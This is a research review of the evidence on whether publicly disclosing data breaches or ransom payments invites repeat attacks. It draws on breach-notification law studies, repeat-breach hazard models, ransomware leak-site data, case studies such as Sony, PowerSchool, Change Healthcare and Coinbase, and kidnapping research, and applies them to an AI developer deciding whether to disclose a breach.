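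In that draft, the researchers divided the eight years into half-years, giving 800 observations from 50 states, and adjusted for income, unemployment, population, other consumer fraud and two related credit laws. The result held when they also adjusted for how often local newspapers mentioned identity theft, since publicity about a new law might prompt more victims to complain. They found no larger effect from stricter laws, and some evidence that the effect was short-lived.

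The draft measures all reported identity theft, including thefts unrelated to companies. If the laws affected only thefts caused by breaches, and these were 30% of the total, a 5.7% fall in the total would require a 19% fall in them. The 5.7% figure is therefore hard to interpret, though the direction of the effect is clear.

The effect also seems to have faded. Vaaler and Greenwood found a fall of about 5% between 2005 and 2010, close to the earlier result, but only an insignificant 3% over the whole period to 2019. Kesari (2024) compared laws with different provisions. According to Vaaler and Greenwood, who cite a working paper version, some effects on identity theft were negative and others positive, so treating all the laws as one policy may hide differences between them.

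Even a lasting fall in identity theft would not show that attackers broke into fewer companies. A person who receives a breach notice can cancel a card or freeze their credit report, which stops a thief from opening accounts in their name even if the company's security is as bad as before. But many people did little. Fewer than 10% of the 163,000 consumers affected by a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint used the free credit monitoring they were offered. If an AI developer is breached, notices can help customers protect themselves when their data is stolen, but they don't offer this protection when model weights are stolen.

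### The cost of disclosure to companies

Breach notification laws are supposed to improve security partly by making breaches expensive for companies. In *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) tested whether customers take their business elsewhere after a company is breached. In 2014, thieves stole 56 million card numbers from the American retailer Home Depot. The journalist Brian Krebs broke the news on September 2, and the company acknowledged the breach that month.

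The researchers obtained debit card transactions from one large bank, covering 302 Home Depot stores over 20 weeks. All the stores belonged to the breached company, so none was an obvious control. The researchers instead compared the 188 stores within three miles of a Lowe's, the main competitor, with the 114 stores farther away. Angry customers could easily switch only if a Lowe's was nearby. After the disclosure, sales trends in the two groups did not detectably differ.

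The sales estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of about 16% at the stores near a Lowe's, relative to the others. The estimate for visits is more precise, and makes a relative fall of more than about 5% unlikely. But this comparison would miss a cutback that was equal at all stores. Hydari and colleagues also cite a study of another retailer, in which customers of the breached sales channel spent less through it. Some moved to the retailer's other channel, and the effect faded over time.

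An AI developer's customers can often switch to a rival's model, as Home Depot shoppers with a Lowe's nearby can switch stores. Business customers who send confidential documents to a model may also care more about a breach than shoppers do, since a bank can replace a stolen card. The Home Depot result is therefore weak evidence about how much revenue an AI developer would lose.

Breached firms also face costs other than lost sales. The retailer TJX reported costs of $178 million from a breach it disclosed in 2007, according to Romanosky and colleagues, although its quarterly profit was up 47% a year later. Singh, Rana and colleagues (2025) studied 355 listed US firms and found that they spent less on research and development, relative to sales, after disclosing breaches. The fall was larger at high-tech firms and smaller at firms with high market values. A leading AI developer may be both,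 so it's unclear what to expect from one. The breaches themselves also cost money, so disclosure may not have caused the fall.

Managers may respond to costs they fear even if those costs rarely occur. Ashraf and Sunder (2023), in *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?*, found that the cost of equity, roughly the return investors demand for holding a company's shares, fell on average after states passed breach notification laws. They argue that the laws encouraged managers to reduce cyber risk. This fits Kim and colleagues' evidence on executives and internal controls, and suggests that the laws could improve security even if firms lose few customers.

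### What fewer recorded breaches could mean

A fall in recorded breaches could reflect better defences, and the repairs to internal controls support this explanation. Firms might also have detected fewer breaches, because a company that must announce every breach it finds has a reason not to look hard. However, Laube and Böhme's model predicts that compulsory reporting leads firms to spend too much on detection, and better IT controls should also reveal more breaches. Reduced detection therefore seems a less likely explanation for Kim and colleagues' result, but breach records alone can't rule it out.

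Attackers might also have made fewer attempts, perhaps because stolen data loses value once its owners have been warned. Or they might have moved to other targets, which would exaggerate the law's estimated benefit. Suppose two states each have 100 breaches, and a law in one drives 30 of them to the other. The first state now has 70 and the second 130, so difference-in-differences gives an effect of −60 breaches, although the total hasn't changed.

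It is also uncertain how far the results apply to AI developers' most valuable secrets. The laws cover personal data, so a developer may have to notify users if it loses their account details, but not if only weights or research secrets are stolen. Separate reporting laws now apply to some AI developers. Some improvements, such as tighter control of employees' accounts, would protect both personal data and secrets. But a company could also respond by protecting its customer database better while leaving its weights as exposed as before.

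A more basic limitation is that these laws change behaviour before any breach happens. If a firm improves its security because it fears having to send notices, and so avoids a breach, the studies count that as an effect of the law. They therefore combine the effect of expecting to disclose with the effect of disclosing, and the two effects could be opposite.

Suppose that, without a law, 100 of 1,000 firms suffer a breach and 10% of those suffer a second, making 110 breaches in all. With a law, better security cuts first breaches to 80, but the publicity raises the chance of a second to 15%. The total falls about 16%, to 92, even though each announcement makes another breach more likely. A legislator might welcome that result, but a developer that has just been breached would care more about the rise from 10% to 15%. Researchers can estimate that rise only by following breached organisations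 until their next breach.

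## Following breached organisations until their next breach

An organisation breached in 2010 had six years to suffer another breach by the end of 2016, while one breached in December 2016 had only a few weeks. A study that only counted second breaches would make the December organisation look safer. Researchers avoid this with a hazard model, which estimates how often the next breach happens among organisations that haven't yet had it. They include each organisation for as long as they could observe it, without assuming that it stayed safe afterwards.

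In the simplest version, the rate of further breaches stays constant over time, and each characteristic of an organisation multiplies it by a hazard ratio. If the usual rate is 4% a year, a characteristic with a hazard ratio of 1.5 raises it to 6%, and one with a ratio of 0.5 lowers it to 2%. The ratio compares yearly rates, so it doesn't apply exactly to the share of organisations breached again over a longer period. After five years, about 18% of organisations with the 4% rate would have had another breach, compared with about 26% of those with the 6% rate.

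### Repeat breaches in the United States

Buckman, Bockstedt and colleagues (2018), in *Do Organizations Learn from a Data Breach?*, applied this method to 2,488 breaches from 2010 to 2016 in Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's database. The breaches involved 2,221 organisations, 172 of which had more than one breach, for a total of 267 repeat breaches. The researchers measured the time from when one breach became public to when the next one did.

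The table gives some results from their fullest model. A lower percentage in the last column means chance is a less likely explanation.

| Characteristic | Hazard ratio | Rate of the next breach | Significance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| State law requires notice to the attorney general | 1.478 | 48% higher | 1% |
| State law requires notice to credit agencies | 0.702 | 30% lower | 5% |
| State has any notification law | 4.952 | 395% higher | 10% |
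| Last breach was a system hack | 0.269 | 73% lower | 1% |
| Last breach was a lost or stolen portable device | 0.307 | 69% lower | 1% |
| Last breach was an unintended disclosure | 0.450 | 55% lower | 1% |

Buckman and colleagues misread some of these ratios in their text. They describe the attorney general result as a 137% increase, but a hazard ratio of 1.478 means the rate was 48% higher. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from 11% to 96% higher. They also describe the result for having any notification law as a 492% increase, when the correct figure is 395%.

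Even the corrected figure for notification laws is very weak evidence, because 98.3% of the records came from places with such a law. Only about 42 records, and about two of the 267 repeat breaches, came from places without one. The confidence interval runs from a slightly lower rate of repeat breaches to one 29 times as high.

The result for system hacks may not show that organisations learn from being hacked, because the ratios compare each type of breach with breaches of unspecified type, which make up about 2.5% of the records. Buckman and colleagues say these are generally cases in which the organisation didn't know what had happened to its records. Such organisations may well have poor security, which would make every other group look good by comparison. Organisations that had been hacked did little better than those that had lost a laptop or memory stick.

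The researchers suggest that technical flaws are easier to fix than employees' behaviour. The similar result for lost devices counts against this, because employees are often at fault for those losses. A "subsequent breach" could be of any type, and only about a third of the repeats were hacks. A hospital that is hacked and later loses a folder of paper records therefore counts as a repeat victim. An AI developer can't learn much from this about whether hackers will return.

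### Why recorded repeats can rise when attacks do not

Buckman and colleagues think that organisations that must notify officials enter the database more often, so more of their repeat breaches become visible. They don't claim that notifying an attorney general attracts attackers.

Better recording can make repeat breaches appear to rise when they have actually fallen, as it can for breaches generally. If a state introduces a duty to disclose breaches and repeat breaches then fall from 100 to 80 a year, but the share recorded in a public database rises from 40% to 70%, the number recorded rises from 40 to 56.

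Bisogni, Asghari and van Eeten (2017), in *Estimating the size of the iceberg from its tip*, provide some evidence for this explanation. They compared the breaches reported across US states in 2014 and 2015, adjusting for the number of organisations in each sector. States whose attorneys general published notices had 43% more reported breaches. Where the attorney general received notices but didn't publish them, the difference was only 5% and not statistically significant.

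This alone can't rule out that attackers read the published notices, because publication informs both attackers and researchers. Bisogni and colleagues assumed that organisations in the same sector were equally likely to suffer a breach in every state, so they would have counted any real difference in attacks as a difference in reporting. But they also found that reported breaches were typically smallest in the states that published notices. Better recording would explain this, since small breaches seldom reach the news. It's less clear why extra attackers would cause mainly small breaches.

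Better recording could therefore explain most or all of the 48% increase, but it fits the results for credit agencies less well. Bisogni and colleagues found 34% more reported breaches where companies had to notify these agencies, yet Buckman and colleagues found a lower rate of repeat breaches under the same requirement. The conflict may not matter much, because the lower rate was statistically significant in only one of the four versions of the model that included this requirement, while the attorney general result was significant in all four.

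### When the next breach happens

Buckman and colleagues also ran two versions of their model that let the rate of repeat breaches change over time. Both fitted the data better than the constant-rate version, and both implied that the rate rose with time since the last breach. This is some evidence against publicity attracting a rush of attackers, since one might then expect the rate to be highest soon after an announcement.

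It is weak evidence, though, because the breaches are dated by when they became public. A hack that happened a month after an announcement might not appear in the data for another half a year. Delays also vary by type of breach, and Jia, Pan and Shan, in *Timing and Scale of U.S. Data Breaches*, found that companies took about 79 days longer to report breaches by insiders than breaches by outsiders. If a hack happened 180 days after an insider breach, their public dates might be only 101 days apart.

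Reporting delays can also change within the period a study covers. *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (2023) found that the average delay for small breaches in Indiana rose from about 2.2 quarters before late 2017 to 2.9 quarters by 2021. Researchers using data from both periods could mistake slower reporting for a change in the time between attacks.

Yahoo suffered breaches in 2013 and 2014 but announced them only later, within months of each other. In a hazard model based on public dates, Yahoo appears to have been breached again soon after a disclosure.

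### Comparing each firm with itself

Buckman and colleagues' first study also can't separate the effect of a law from earlier differences in risk between organisations. For example, it adjusted for sector but not for size. A later study, *Fool Me Twice?* (Buckman, Hashim and colleagues, 2019), followed 4,622 firms after their first recorded breach, using data from 2005 to 2016. It compared each firm with itself as state laws changed, so lasting differences between firms cancel out.

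A duty to notify the attorney general no longer had a statistically significant effect. The estimate was 0.044 extra breaches per firm per year, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.08 fewer to 0.17 more. The firms averaged only 0.036 breaches a year, so this interval includes very large effects in both directions and doesn't show that the duty has no effect.

Laws that let customers sue were associated with 0.054 fewer repeat breaches per firm per year. The researchers call this a 50% fall because they mistake the model's constant, 0.108, for the average. The constant is roughly the model's prediction for a firm under none of the five policies they studied. The actual average is 0.036, which is smaller than the estimated fall, so the 50% figure doesn't describe a typical firm. Repeat breaches may still have fallen under these laws, though Vaaler and Greenwood found no significant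 change in total breaches.

One of the study's robustness checks is relevant to event dependence, although the researchers don't discuss it in those terms. After controlling for lasting differences between firms, they estimated that a breach in one year was associated with 0.026 more breaches in the next, a large increase compared with the average of 0.036. This suggests that permanent differences in risk don't explain all repeat breaches. But temporary differences, such as a badly managed merger, could still cause two breaches in a row. The estimate also combines the effect of the breach with the effect of the news about it.

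### Which firms have repeat breaches

*Estimating the Contextual Risk of Data Breach* (Sen and Borle, 2015) linked an organisation's breach risk to its location, its industry and the type of breach it had suffered before. *How do repeated data breaches affect firm policies?* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied US companies with more than one breach. It covered 1,014 breaches, according to *How data breaches inform company methods and policies*, a summary from UCCS, where Peng works. Repeats were more likely at large firms, at firms with many institutional investors and at firms that spent more on research, equipment and advertising. The summary attributes this to such firms being better known, more complex or richer in trade secrets.

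A leading AI developer has most of these characteristics, so it would probably suffer repeat attacks whether or not it disclosed them. Peng and colleagues also found that firms spent more on research and advertising after repeated breaches. Research spending therefore predicts repeat breaches and also rises after them, which makes cause and effect hard to separate.

Nwankpa and Schooley (2025), in *Understanding the antecedents of repeat data breach incidents for firms*, propose that dependence on outside suppliers, share price and several changes of senior executives help predict a second breach. If a security chief loses their job because of a public breach, and the security team then loses direction, disclosure could make another breach more likely even if it attracts no new attackers. This mechanism is plausible, but the paper presents early-stage research, so it doesn't yet provide much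 evidence.

Companies' disclosures about their general exposure to attacks also seem to predict breaches. Wu (2025), in *Essays on Cybersecurity Risks*, counted cybersecurity terms in the risk sections of 70,105 annual reports by listed US firms. The average report had 480 such terms. About 350 more terms were associated with roughly 32% higher odds of a breach before the next report. Terms about inflation did not predict breaches, so the result doesn't simply reflect a habit of writing at length about risks.

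The most likely explanation is that firms write more about cybersecurity when they know they are at risk. Wu found that firms added about 23 terms after a breach, and about seven after a competitor's breach. Attackers might also read the reports, but general warnings contain little they could use. Wu also used language models to rate the tone of these passages, and found that a more negative tone was associated with fewer later breaches in the ratings from two of the models, GPT-4 and finBERT. Wu suggests that firms which write more cautiously about the risk may also manage it better.

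Past breaches were a much stronger predictor than any wording. In Wu's simplest comparison, a firm with a breach in one reporting period had about 36 times the usual odds of another in the next. That comparison did not adjust for size or industry, so much of the difference probably existed before the first breach. Competitors' breaches did not predict a firm's own, which suggests that news of a breach does not regularly draw attackers to a whole industry.

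### The attacks that companies hide

All these studies depend on breaches that became public, and Amir, Levi and Livne found that managers tend to withhold the severe ones. Their explanation starts from the fact that silence can also lower a company's share price. Investors who suspect a hidden attack mark the shares down by its probability multiplied by the loss they would expect from it.

Share price losses averaged 0.72% for disclosed attacks and 3.56% for attacks that outsiders uncovered. If the losses from disclosed attacks are spread evenly from zero upwards, the largest was about twice the average, or 1.44%. In share price terms, disclosing an attack that severe makes sense only if investors already think the chance of a hidden attack is at least 1.44 ÷ 3.56, or about 40%. Investors seldom have reason to be that suspicious, so managers usually do better by hiding a severe attack, at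 least until someone finds out.

Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) later found significant insider trading in the attacks that companies withheld, which suggests that some managers know very well what they are hiding. Managers were less likely to trade on the information before disclosing it if state law clearly required them to report the attack.

This selection can distort a study even if every second breach becomes public. Suppose that 100 companies suffer a severe attack and 100 a mild one, and that 30% of the first group and 10% of the second are attacked again within a year. Companies disclose 40 of the severe attacks and 90 of the mild ones. Of the 130 companies that disclosed, 21 (16%) are attacked again, compared with 20% of all 200 companies.

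If a new law made all 200 companies disclose, the recorded repeat rate would rise from 16% to 20% even though nobody was attacked more often. Comparing the two groups would instead make disclosure appear protective, because 19 of the 70 silent companies (27%) are attacked again, against 16% of those that disclosed. The difference arises because the disclosed attacks were milder. Hidden attacks also confuse the order of events. A company that hides a severe intrusion in January and discloses a lost laptop in June enters the data as a first-time victim in June.

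Researchers can sometimes estimate how many attacks are missing from their records by comparing separate lists. If the police know of 100 attacks, a security company knows of 80, and 20 are on both lists, then the police know of a quarter of the security company's cases. If they also know of a quarter of all other attacks, there were about 400 in total. *Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Junger and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this method for attacks on Dutch businesses, with three data sources, including police reports. The method can correct a total, but it can't identify which companies stayed silent or whether they were attacked again.

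### The attacks on Sony in 2011

Averages over thousands of breaches may also hide a few organisations that become famous targets. In April 2011, hackers stole data from Sony's PlayStation Network, which had 77 million accounts. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sony Data breach is sophisticated attack* (2011), Sony began investigating on April 19 and told customers on April 26. More attacks on Sony followed over the next few weeks.

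Disclosure can't explain the first attacks on Sony, which came weeks before the breach. The hacking group Anonymous flooded several Sony companies with traffic to disrupt their services. In a letter to Congress quoted by The Register (2011), Sony's chairman Kazuo Hirai described this as a protest against a lawsuit Sony had brought against a hacker. In early May, Sony discovered that someone had also taken data from its online games division, but according to its account on GamesIndustry.biz, this had happened around the same time as the first theft, so it wasn't a response to the disclosure. A study based on the dates when breaches became public would still record a repeat breach within a week of disclosure.

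The attacks by LulzSec, another hacking group, better illustrate what publicity might do. International Business Times (2011) reported that in early June, LulzSec published personal data from Sony Pictures and promised on Twitter to release it in ways that would "ensure maximum embarrassment and exposure". The group claimed to have reached everything with a single "injection", a simple attack that slips commands into a website's database. The Christian Science Monitor's *Sony hackers* noted that the attack came as Sony's executives were trying to reassure Congress about the company's security.

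LulzSec doesn't seem to have wanted money. According to a court document quoted by the US Department of Justice, its goal was the "raw, uninterrupted, chaotic thrill of entertainment and anarchy". Refusing to pay ransoms wouldn't discourage attackers like this. For them, a breach already in the news makes the next one more rewarding, because journalists are watching and every reassurance from the company is a chance to embarrass it.

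It is unclear how much the disclosure mattered. International Business Times presumed that LulzSec was also retaliating for the lawsuit, and Sony's weak defences would have made it an easy target in any case. Sony could hardly have kept the breach secret, with so many customers' data at risk. Still, leading AI developers are also famous, and some people resent them for reasons unrelated to security, so their experience after a public breach might be closer to Sony's than to that of the average organisation in a breach database.

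## Ransom payments, publicity and repeat extortion

Estimates of how often extortion victims who pay are attacked again vary widely. In 2021 the security company Cybereason surveyed nearly 1,300 security professionals and found that 80% of organisations that had paid a ransom suffered another attack. In its 2024 survey, the figure was 78%. *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) examined 481 ransomware attacks on organisations between 2019 and the start of 2023, using files from the police and an incident-response company. Only 17 victims had another ransomware incident. None of the 119 victims that paid had one within a year, although nine faced new demands for money.

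The security company Orange Cyberdefense (2024) has tracked leak sites since 2020 and recorded over 11,200 victims. Cybersecurity Asia's *Breaking the Cycle* reports that Orange found 207 cases in which a victim's name reappeared. Voce and Morgan's *Ransomware targeting individuals and small businesses* (2025) reports a survey of 331 Australian victims for the Australian Institute of Criminology.

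| Source | Who is covered | What counts as a repeat | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybereason | Organisations that said they had paid | Another ransomware attack | No common limit | 80% |
| Meurs and colleagues | 481 attacks on organisations | Another ransomware incident | 2019 to 2022 | 3.5% |
| Meurs and colleagues | 119 victims that paid | A new demand after payment | 2019 to 2022 | 7.6% |
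| Orange Cyberdefense | Victims named on leak sites | The same name listed again | 2020 to early 2024 | 1.8 repeats per 100 victims |
| Voce and Morgan | Individuals and small-business owners | More than one ransom message | 12 months | 51.7% |

### What counts as another attack

Survey respondents may count failed attempts as attacks, while police files mostly contain attacks that did damage. Meurs and colleagues also removed attempted attacks from their data. The vendor figure has no fixed time limit, so an organisation that paid five years ago has had much more time to be attacked again than one that paid last month.

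A bigger problem is that the 80% figure has no equivalent for organisations that refused to pay. Voce and Morgan cite a survey by the security company Sophos in which 66% of medium and large organisations said that ransomware had affected at least one of their devices in the past year. If every organisation faced that risk each year, 88% would suffer an attack within two years, whether or not they had ever paid a ransom.

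Recorded attacks are much rarer in the setting the police files cover. Meurs and colleagues cite an estimate that 1.3% of large Dutch companies and 0.6% of medium ones suffer a ransomware attack each year. At 1.3%, about 2.6% would have one within two years, not far below the 3.5% in the files. Two years is a rough guess at how long the files would have captured a typical victim's later attacks. Still, most of the gap between 80% and 3.5% could come from what each source counts as an attack, and neither figure is good evidence that paying raises the risk.

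The files probably miss some repeats, since Dutch companies report only around 40% of ransomware attacks to the police. If the researchers could have followed all 119 payers for a full year, finding no reinfections would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.5%, or about 6% if only 40% of second attacks reached the files. Some payers had less than a year of follow-up, because the data end on 1 January 2023. Even so, it's hard to see how a true rate near 80% could have produced no cases.

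It is less clear whether paying has a smaller effect. About a quarter of the 481 victims paid, so if payment made no difference, we would expect about four of the 17 repeat victims to have paid the first time. If paying doubled the risk, we would expect about seven. Meurs and colleagues report only that some had paid and others hadn't, and 17 cases would be too few to distinguish these possibilities anyway. They conclude that payment probably didn't determine who was attacked again, which seems reasonable but doesn't rule out a moderate effect.

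The available details of the 17 cases suggest that weak defences were important. Two victims restored their systems from backups without removing the attackers' software, and were infected again within days. Seven paid after a later attack. Most of these had networks without internal barriers, so the attackers could find and destroy the backups. Another seven recovered from a later attack without paying, and at least two of them had bought better backups after the earlier one. The last victim was attacked again about 18 months later, but detected the intrusion before the attackers could lock any files.

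The Australian figure of 51.7% also measures something different, because a person can receive a ransom message without a new break-in. For a follow-up study, *Victim decision-making during ransomware attacks*, Voce and Morgan (2026) interviewed 33 victims. Some had received emails quoting an old password, apparently taken from another company's data breach, and found nothing wrong with their own devices. One recognised a password from 2003. The senders of such emails can contact the same person many times at almost no cost.

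The 2025 study warns that paying increases the chance of becoming a victim again, but its figures don't test this. Among people who received more than one message, 21.5% had paid after an earlier one. The share was 40.5% for owners of small and medium businesses and 10.0% for everyone else. Testing whether payers receive more messages would also require knowing how many people who received only one had paid.

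### New demands without a new attack

The nine victims in the police files who faced new demands after paying are examples of re-extortion. Nine out of 119 is a small number, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 14%. Typically, the attackers claimed that the first payment covered only some of the locked computers, or invented extra fees. One company paid €10,000 and then received a demand for about €1.3 million, on the grounds that the price was €10,000 per server. It refused, and spent €2.5 million to €3.5 million on recovery. Another paid €6,000, then a further €4,500, and got its files back. (The researchers altered the amounts slightly to protect the victims' identities.)

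Meurs and colleagues think re-extortion is uncommon because attackers need a good reputation. In 2020, a manufacturer paid €22,000 but received only one of the three keys needed to unlock its files. It used the possibility of bad publicity to get the other two, pointing out to the attackers in private how much the failure would damage their reputation.

This protection depends on the attackers planning to keep operating under the same name. *Ransomware Double Dip* (The Hacker News, 2024), written by two Orange employees, reports that 54% of extortion groups disappear within one to six months. A group that is about to close has little reason to protect its reputation, and its members can start again under another name.

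None of the nine cases involved a second demand over stolen data that the attackers had promised to delete. That kind of repeat demand would be more worrying for an AI developer, because attackers can no longer charge a company for restoring its files once the files are working again, but they can use a copy of stolen data for as long as the data are sensitive. The police files also end before 2023, the year in which Orange says repeat listings on leak sites really began to increase.

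Orange's count includes this reuse of old data, but the company can't separate it from new attacks. It matches victims by name and doesn't download the stolen files, because it considers downloading them unethical. Its researchers offer three explanations for a repeat listing. Someone may have attacked the victim again. The stolen data, or access to the victim's systems, may have passed to another group. Or an affiliate, a criminal who carries out attacks using a ransomware group's software, may have taken the victim's data to a different group.

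Some repeat listings look more like reuse than new attacks. A group called Snatch repeatedly posted victims that eight other groups had already listed, and one organisation appeared on two groups' sites on the same day. According to Cybersecurity Asia, the gaps between listings ranged from one day to 1,301, with a median of 177. SC Media UK's *Victims of Cyber Extortion and Ransomware Increase in 2024* adds that half of the gaps were between 80 and 302 days. These gaps are mostly shorter than in the police files, where the seven victims who paid after a later attack had at least a year between incidents. But Orange had observed more than a third of its victims for less than a year, so it couldn't yet have seen gaps of a year or more for them.

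Leak sites also leave out many victims. When police took down the Hive group in 2023, they found five to six times as many victims as it had listed. If every group listed only a sixth of its victims, and all the repeat listings were new attacks, Orange's 1.8% would mean a true repeat rate of about 11%. The rate of new attacks could be much lower if most repeat listings reused old data. The 11% may also be too high because a victim that refused to pay once may refuse again, which would give its second attack a more than one in six chance of being listed.

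Cybersecurity Asia misreports the Orange data when it says that repeat victimisation rose by 77% in a year. SC Media UK gives 77% as the growth in all victims. Repeats did become more frequent, and Orange counted 39 repeats and 1,046 victims in the first quarter of 2024. Some increase was likely anyway, because the list of earlier victims that a new name could match kept growing.

An Orange adviser told SC Media UK that most organisations on leak sites are there because they haven't paid, so the repeat listings can't show whether payment protects a victim. They do provide some evidence that publicity by attackers leads to further extortion, because a group like Snatch can find another group's victims, and often their files, on a public website. A company's own announcement gives criminals less to use, since it names the victim without including the stolen files.

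### Payment and press coverage

Some victims pay partly to keep an attack out of the news. Max Smeets, who wrote a book on ransomware, tested whether this works using records from LockBit, a ransomware group whose servers police seized in February 2024. The UK's National Crime Agency gave him supervised access to the records. According to Computer Weekly, he compared press coverage of 100 companies that paid LockBit and 100 that refused, and found that journalists were more likely to have written about the companies that paid.

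Smeets calls this a Streisand effect, in which trying to suppress information draws attention to it. The pattern may instead reflect which victims pay. A hospital that can't treat patients for two weeks is more likely than most victims to pay and to appear in the news. Meurs and colleagues found that victims with fully working backups were much less likely to pay, and those victims would also have had shorter interruptions for journalists to notice. Smeets describes the result as initial and hopes to do more research.

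The comparison suggests that a company shouldn't expect a ransom payment to keep an incident secret. An AI developer that pays instead of disclosing an attack, hoping nobody finds out, may get publicity anyway, with the added embarrassment of having paid. However, the comparison concerns news stories about the companies, and a story about an attack doesn't necessarily mention a payment. It also doesn't cover later attacks.

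The LockBit records also showed that the group often kept stolen data after promising to delete it, which the National Crime Agency publicised along with the group's other lies. Before the takedown, 80 LockBit affiliates had received ransom payments. When criminals tried to revive the group, the new version received only eight payments between December 2024 and April 2025. Damage to LockBit's reputation can't fully explain this decline, because police had also seized its servers. Still, a victim that reveals an attacker's broken promise could help later victims decide not to pay, even if it gains little itself.

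### Secret payments, known payments and public refusals

After a secret payment, only the attackers and their associates know that the company was willing to pay. If the payment becomes known, other criminals can act on it too. If the company publicly refuses, they learn that it was unwilling to pay. Many victims also refuse without announcing it, and a good study would need to include them as a fourth group.

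To isolate the effect of publicity, researchers would have to compare victims who paid secretly with those known to have paid, and victims who refused quietly with those who refused publicly. No study seems to have done this for later attacks. Meurs and colleagues separate payers from refusers without distinguishing public decisions from private ones. Smeets connects payment with publicity, but not with what happened afterwards. Nearly all of the victims in Orange's data were publicized, most of them after refusing to pay, so there is no private group for comparison. Three prominent cases show what can follow each decision, but not how often it does.

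PowerSchool, an American company whose software stores school records, paid a ransom after hackers stole data on students and teachers in December 2024. It told schools about the theft in January 2025, and news of the payment soon followed. In May, someone began sending extortion demands to individual school districts. PowerSchool said this wasn't a new incident, because samples of the data matched what the hackers had stolen in December. It acknowledged there had always been a risk that the hackers wouldn't delete the data, despite the assurances and evidence they had provided.

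News of PowerSchool's payment may have encouraged whoever contacted the districts, but that person didn't need it, because they had the data and could tell from it which schools to threaten. Keeping the payment secret would have left the districts just as exposed and less prepared. The new demands went to the company's customers, so a study that counted only repeat attacks on PowerSchool would miss them.

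A victim may have little control over whether a ransom payment stays secret. In February 2024, a ransomware group called ALPHV, or BlackCat, attacked Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims for much of the American health system. In early March, *Wired* reported that a Bitcoin account linked to the group had received $22 million, and that an affiliate had complained on a criminal forum that ALPHV kept all the money. The affiliate claimed to still have the data. ALPHV then shut down. In April, a different group, RansomHub, said it had Change Healthcare's data and demanded another payment.

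Andrew Witty, chief executive of the parent company, UnitedHealth, publicly confirmed the payment to a Senate committee on May 1, after the second demand, so his confirmation can't have caused it. Earlier press reports might have played a part, but the simplest explanation is that a criminal still had the files and wanted money for them. ALPHV's reputation offered no protection, because the group was closing and the person with the data had never received a share of the payment.

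In May 2025 Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, publicly refused to pay a $20 million ransom. It said criminals had bribed some of its overseas customer-support staff to copy customer data, then demanded the money in return for keeping quiet. Coinbase instead offered $20 million as a reward for information leading to the attackers' arrest and conviction, and promised to repay customers whom the criminals had tricked into sending them money. In a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, it estimated the total cost at $180 million to $400 million.

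Coinbase's refusal was unusually believable because the company committed money to pursuing the attackers and accepted costs far above the ransom. An announcement like this should deter later extortionists if anything does. But Coinbase's later record alone couldn't show whether it did, because a large cryptocurrency exchange attracts thieves whatever its ransom policy. Even after a refusal, criminals can use the stolen details to impersonate Coinbase and steal from its customers directly.

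Refusing to pay is also becoming less distinctive. Coveware, a company that handles ransomware cases, reports in *Why zero day downstream mass data extortion campaigns are losing their bite* (2026) that the share of victims who pay is at a record low. In the last quarter of 2025, the median payment was $325,000 and the average was $591,988. If attackers already expect most victims to refuse, they learn little from one more refusal, while a known payment makes a company stand out. Coveware also expects criminals to return to locking files, because that has always been more effective than threatening to publish data.

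Victims often believe that paying will make them targets for further attacks. All but one of the 33 Australian victims whom Voce and Morgan interviewed refused to pay. Their most common reason was distrust of the attackers, but some feared becoming targets again. One expected the attackers to post the details online so that other hackers would know about "a history of paying". The attackers usually wanted only a few hundred dollars, and the interviews can't show whether lists of payers exist or how criminals use them. Even if the fear is exaggerated, it may help keep payment rates low.

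### Evidence from kidnapping for ransom

Kidnapping research comes closer to comparing known payers with known refusers, because the press often reports which governments make concessions. Brandt and colleagues estimated that kidnappers' successes encouraged up to 87% more kidnappings. They used a changepoint model, which estimates the rate of kidnappings and the dates when that rate shifted.

The comparison Jenkins describes covered three groups of countries: the United States and the United Kingdom, which say they don't pay ransoms; the European Union without the UK; and ten countries that reportedly do pay, including France, Germany and Italy. From 2001 to 2013, kidnappers won concessions in 10.7% of cases with American hostages and 23.8% of cases with hostages from the ten countries. Even the strictest policy therefore left kidnappers some chance of success, partly because families, employers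 or other governments could pay.

Horner (2016), in *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off*, a summary from the researchers' university, says that countries that negotiated faced up to 87% more kidnappings than countries that didn't pay. But in the study, 87% is the estimated increase that the US and UK avoided by refusing to pay. Although the US refused, Horner also reports that Americans were the most frequent victims, with 84 kidnapped since 2001. Todd Sandler, one of the researchers, said that Americans would be the main target whatever their government did, and that paying would only make things worse. A leading AI developer could similarly be a frequent target because it was at higher risk to begin with, even if refusing to pay reduced the attacks on it.

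Other researchers doubt that the policies affect who gets kidnapped. Jenkins reviews a 2015 study by Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton at West Point, which found no discernible rise in kidnappings of French citizens, even though the press often accuses France of paying ransoms. They concluded that kidnappers usually take whoever is available. Nationality mattered more after capture, when jihadist groups killed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of their other Western hostages. New America's study of 1,185 Western hostages also found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken. Jenkins thinks further analysis is needed to reconcile these findings with those of Brandt and colleagues.

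The disagreement has a parallel in ransomware. If attackers break into whatever is easiest and look at who the victim is afterwards, knowing that the victim has paid before would mainly affect how much they ask for and how hard they negotiate. Many groups seem to work this way. Orange's adviser described them as opportunistic, and Smeets found that LockBit's affiliates had so many victims that they didn't spend time searching stolen files for compromising material. But an attacker who wants a famous AI company's secrets chooses the target in advance, and a reputation for paying or refusing would be more likely to influence that choice.

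Argentina in the 1970s is an example of extortionists choosing targets by their willingness to pay. According to Jenkins, the government refused to make concessions, so guerrillas switched from kidnapping officials to company executives. Companies routinely paid, and demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. When foreign companies withdrew their expatriate staff, the kidnappers took local employees instead. The kidnappings continued until the government destroyed the groups in a brutal campaign against its opponents. Jenkins doesn't compare companies that paid with companies that refused, so the guerrillas may have chosen executives partly because their employers were rich. Still, the case resembles an AI developer's situation more closely than a national policy does, because the kidnappers could target the organisations that would pay.

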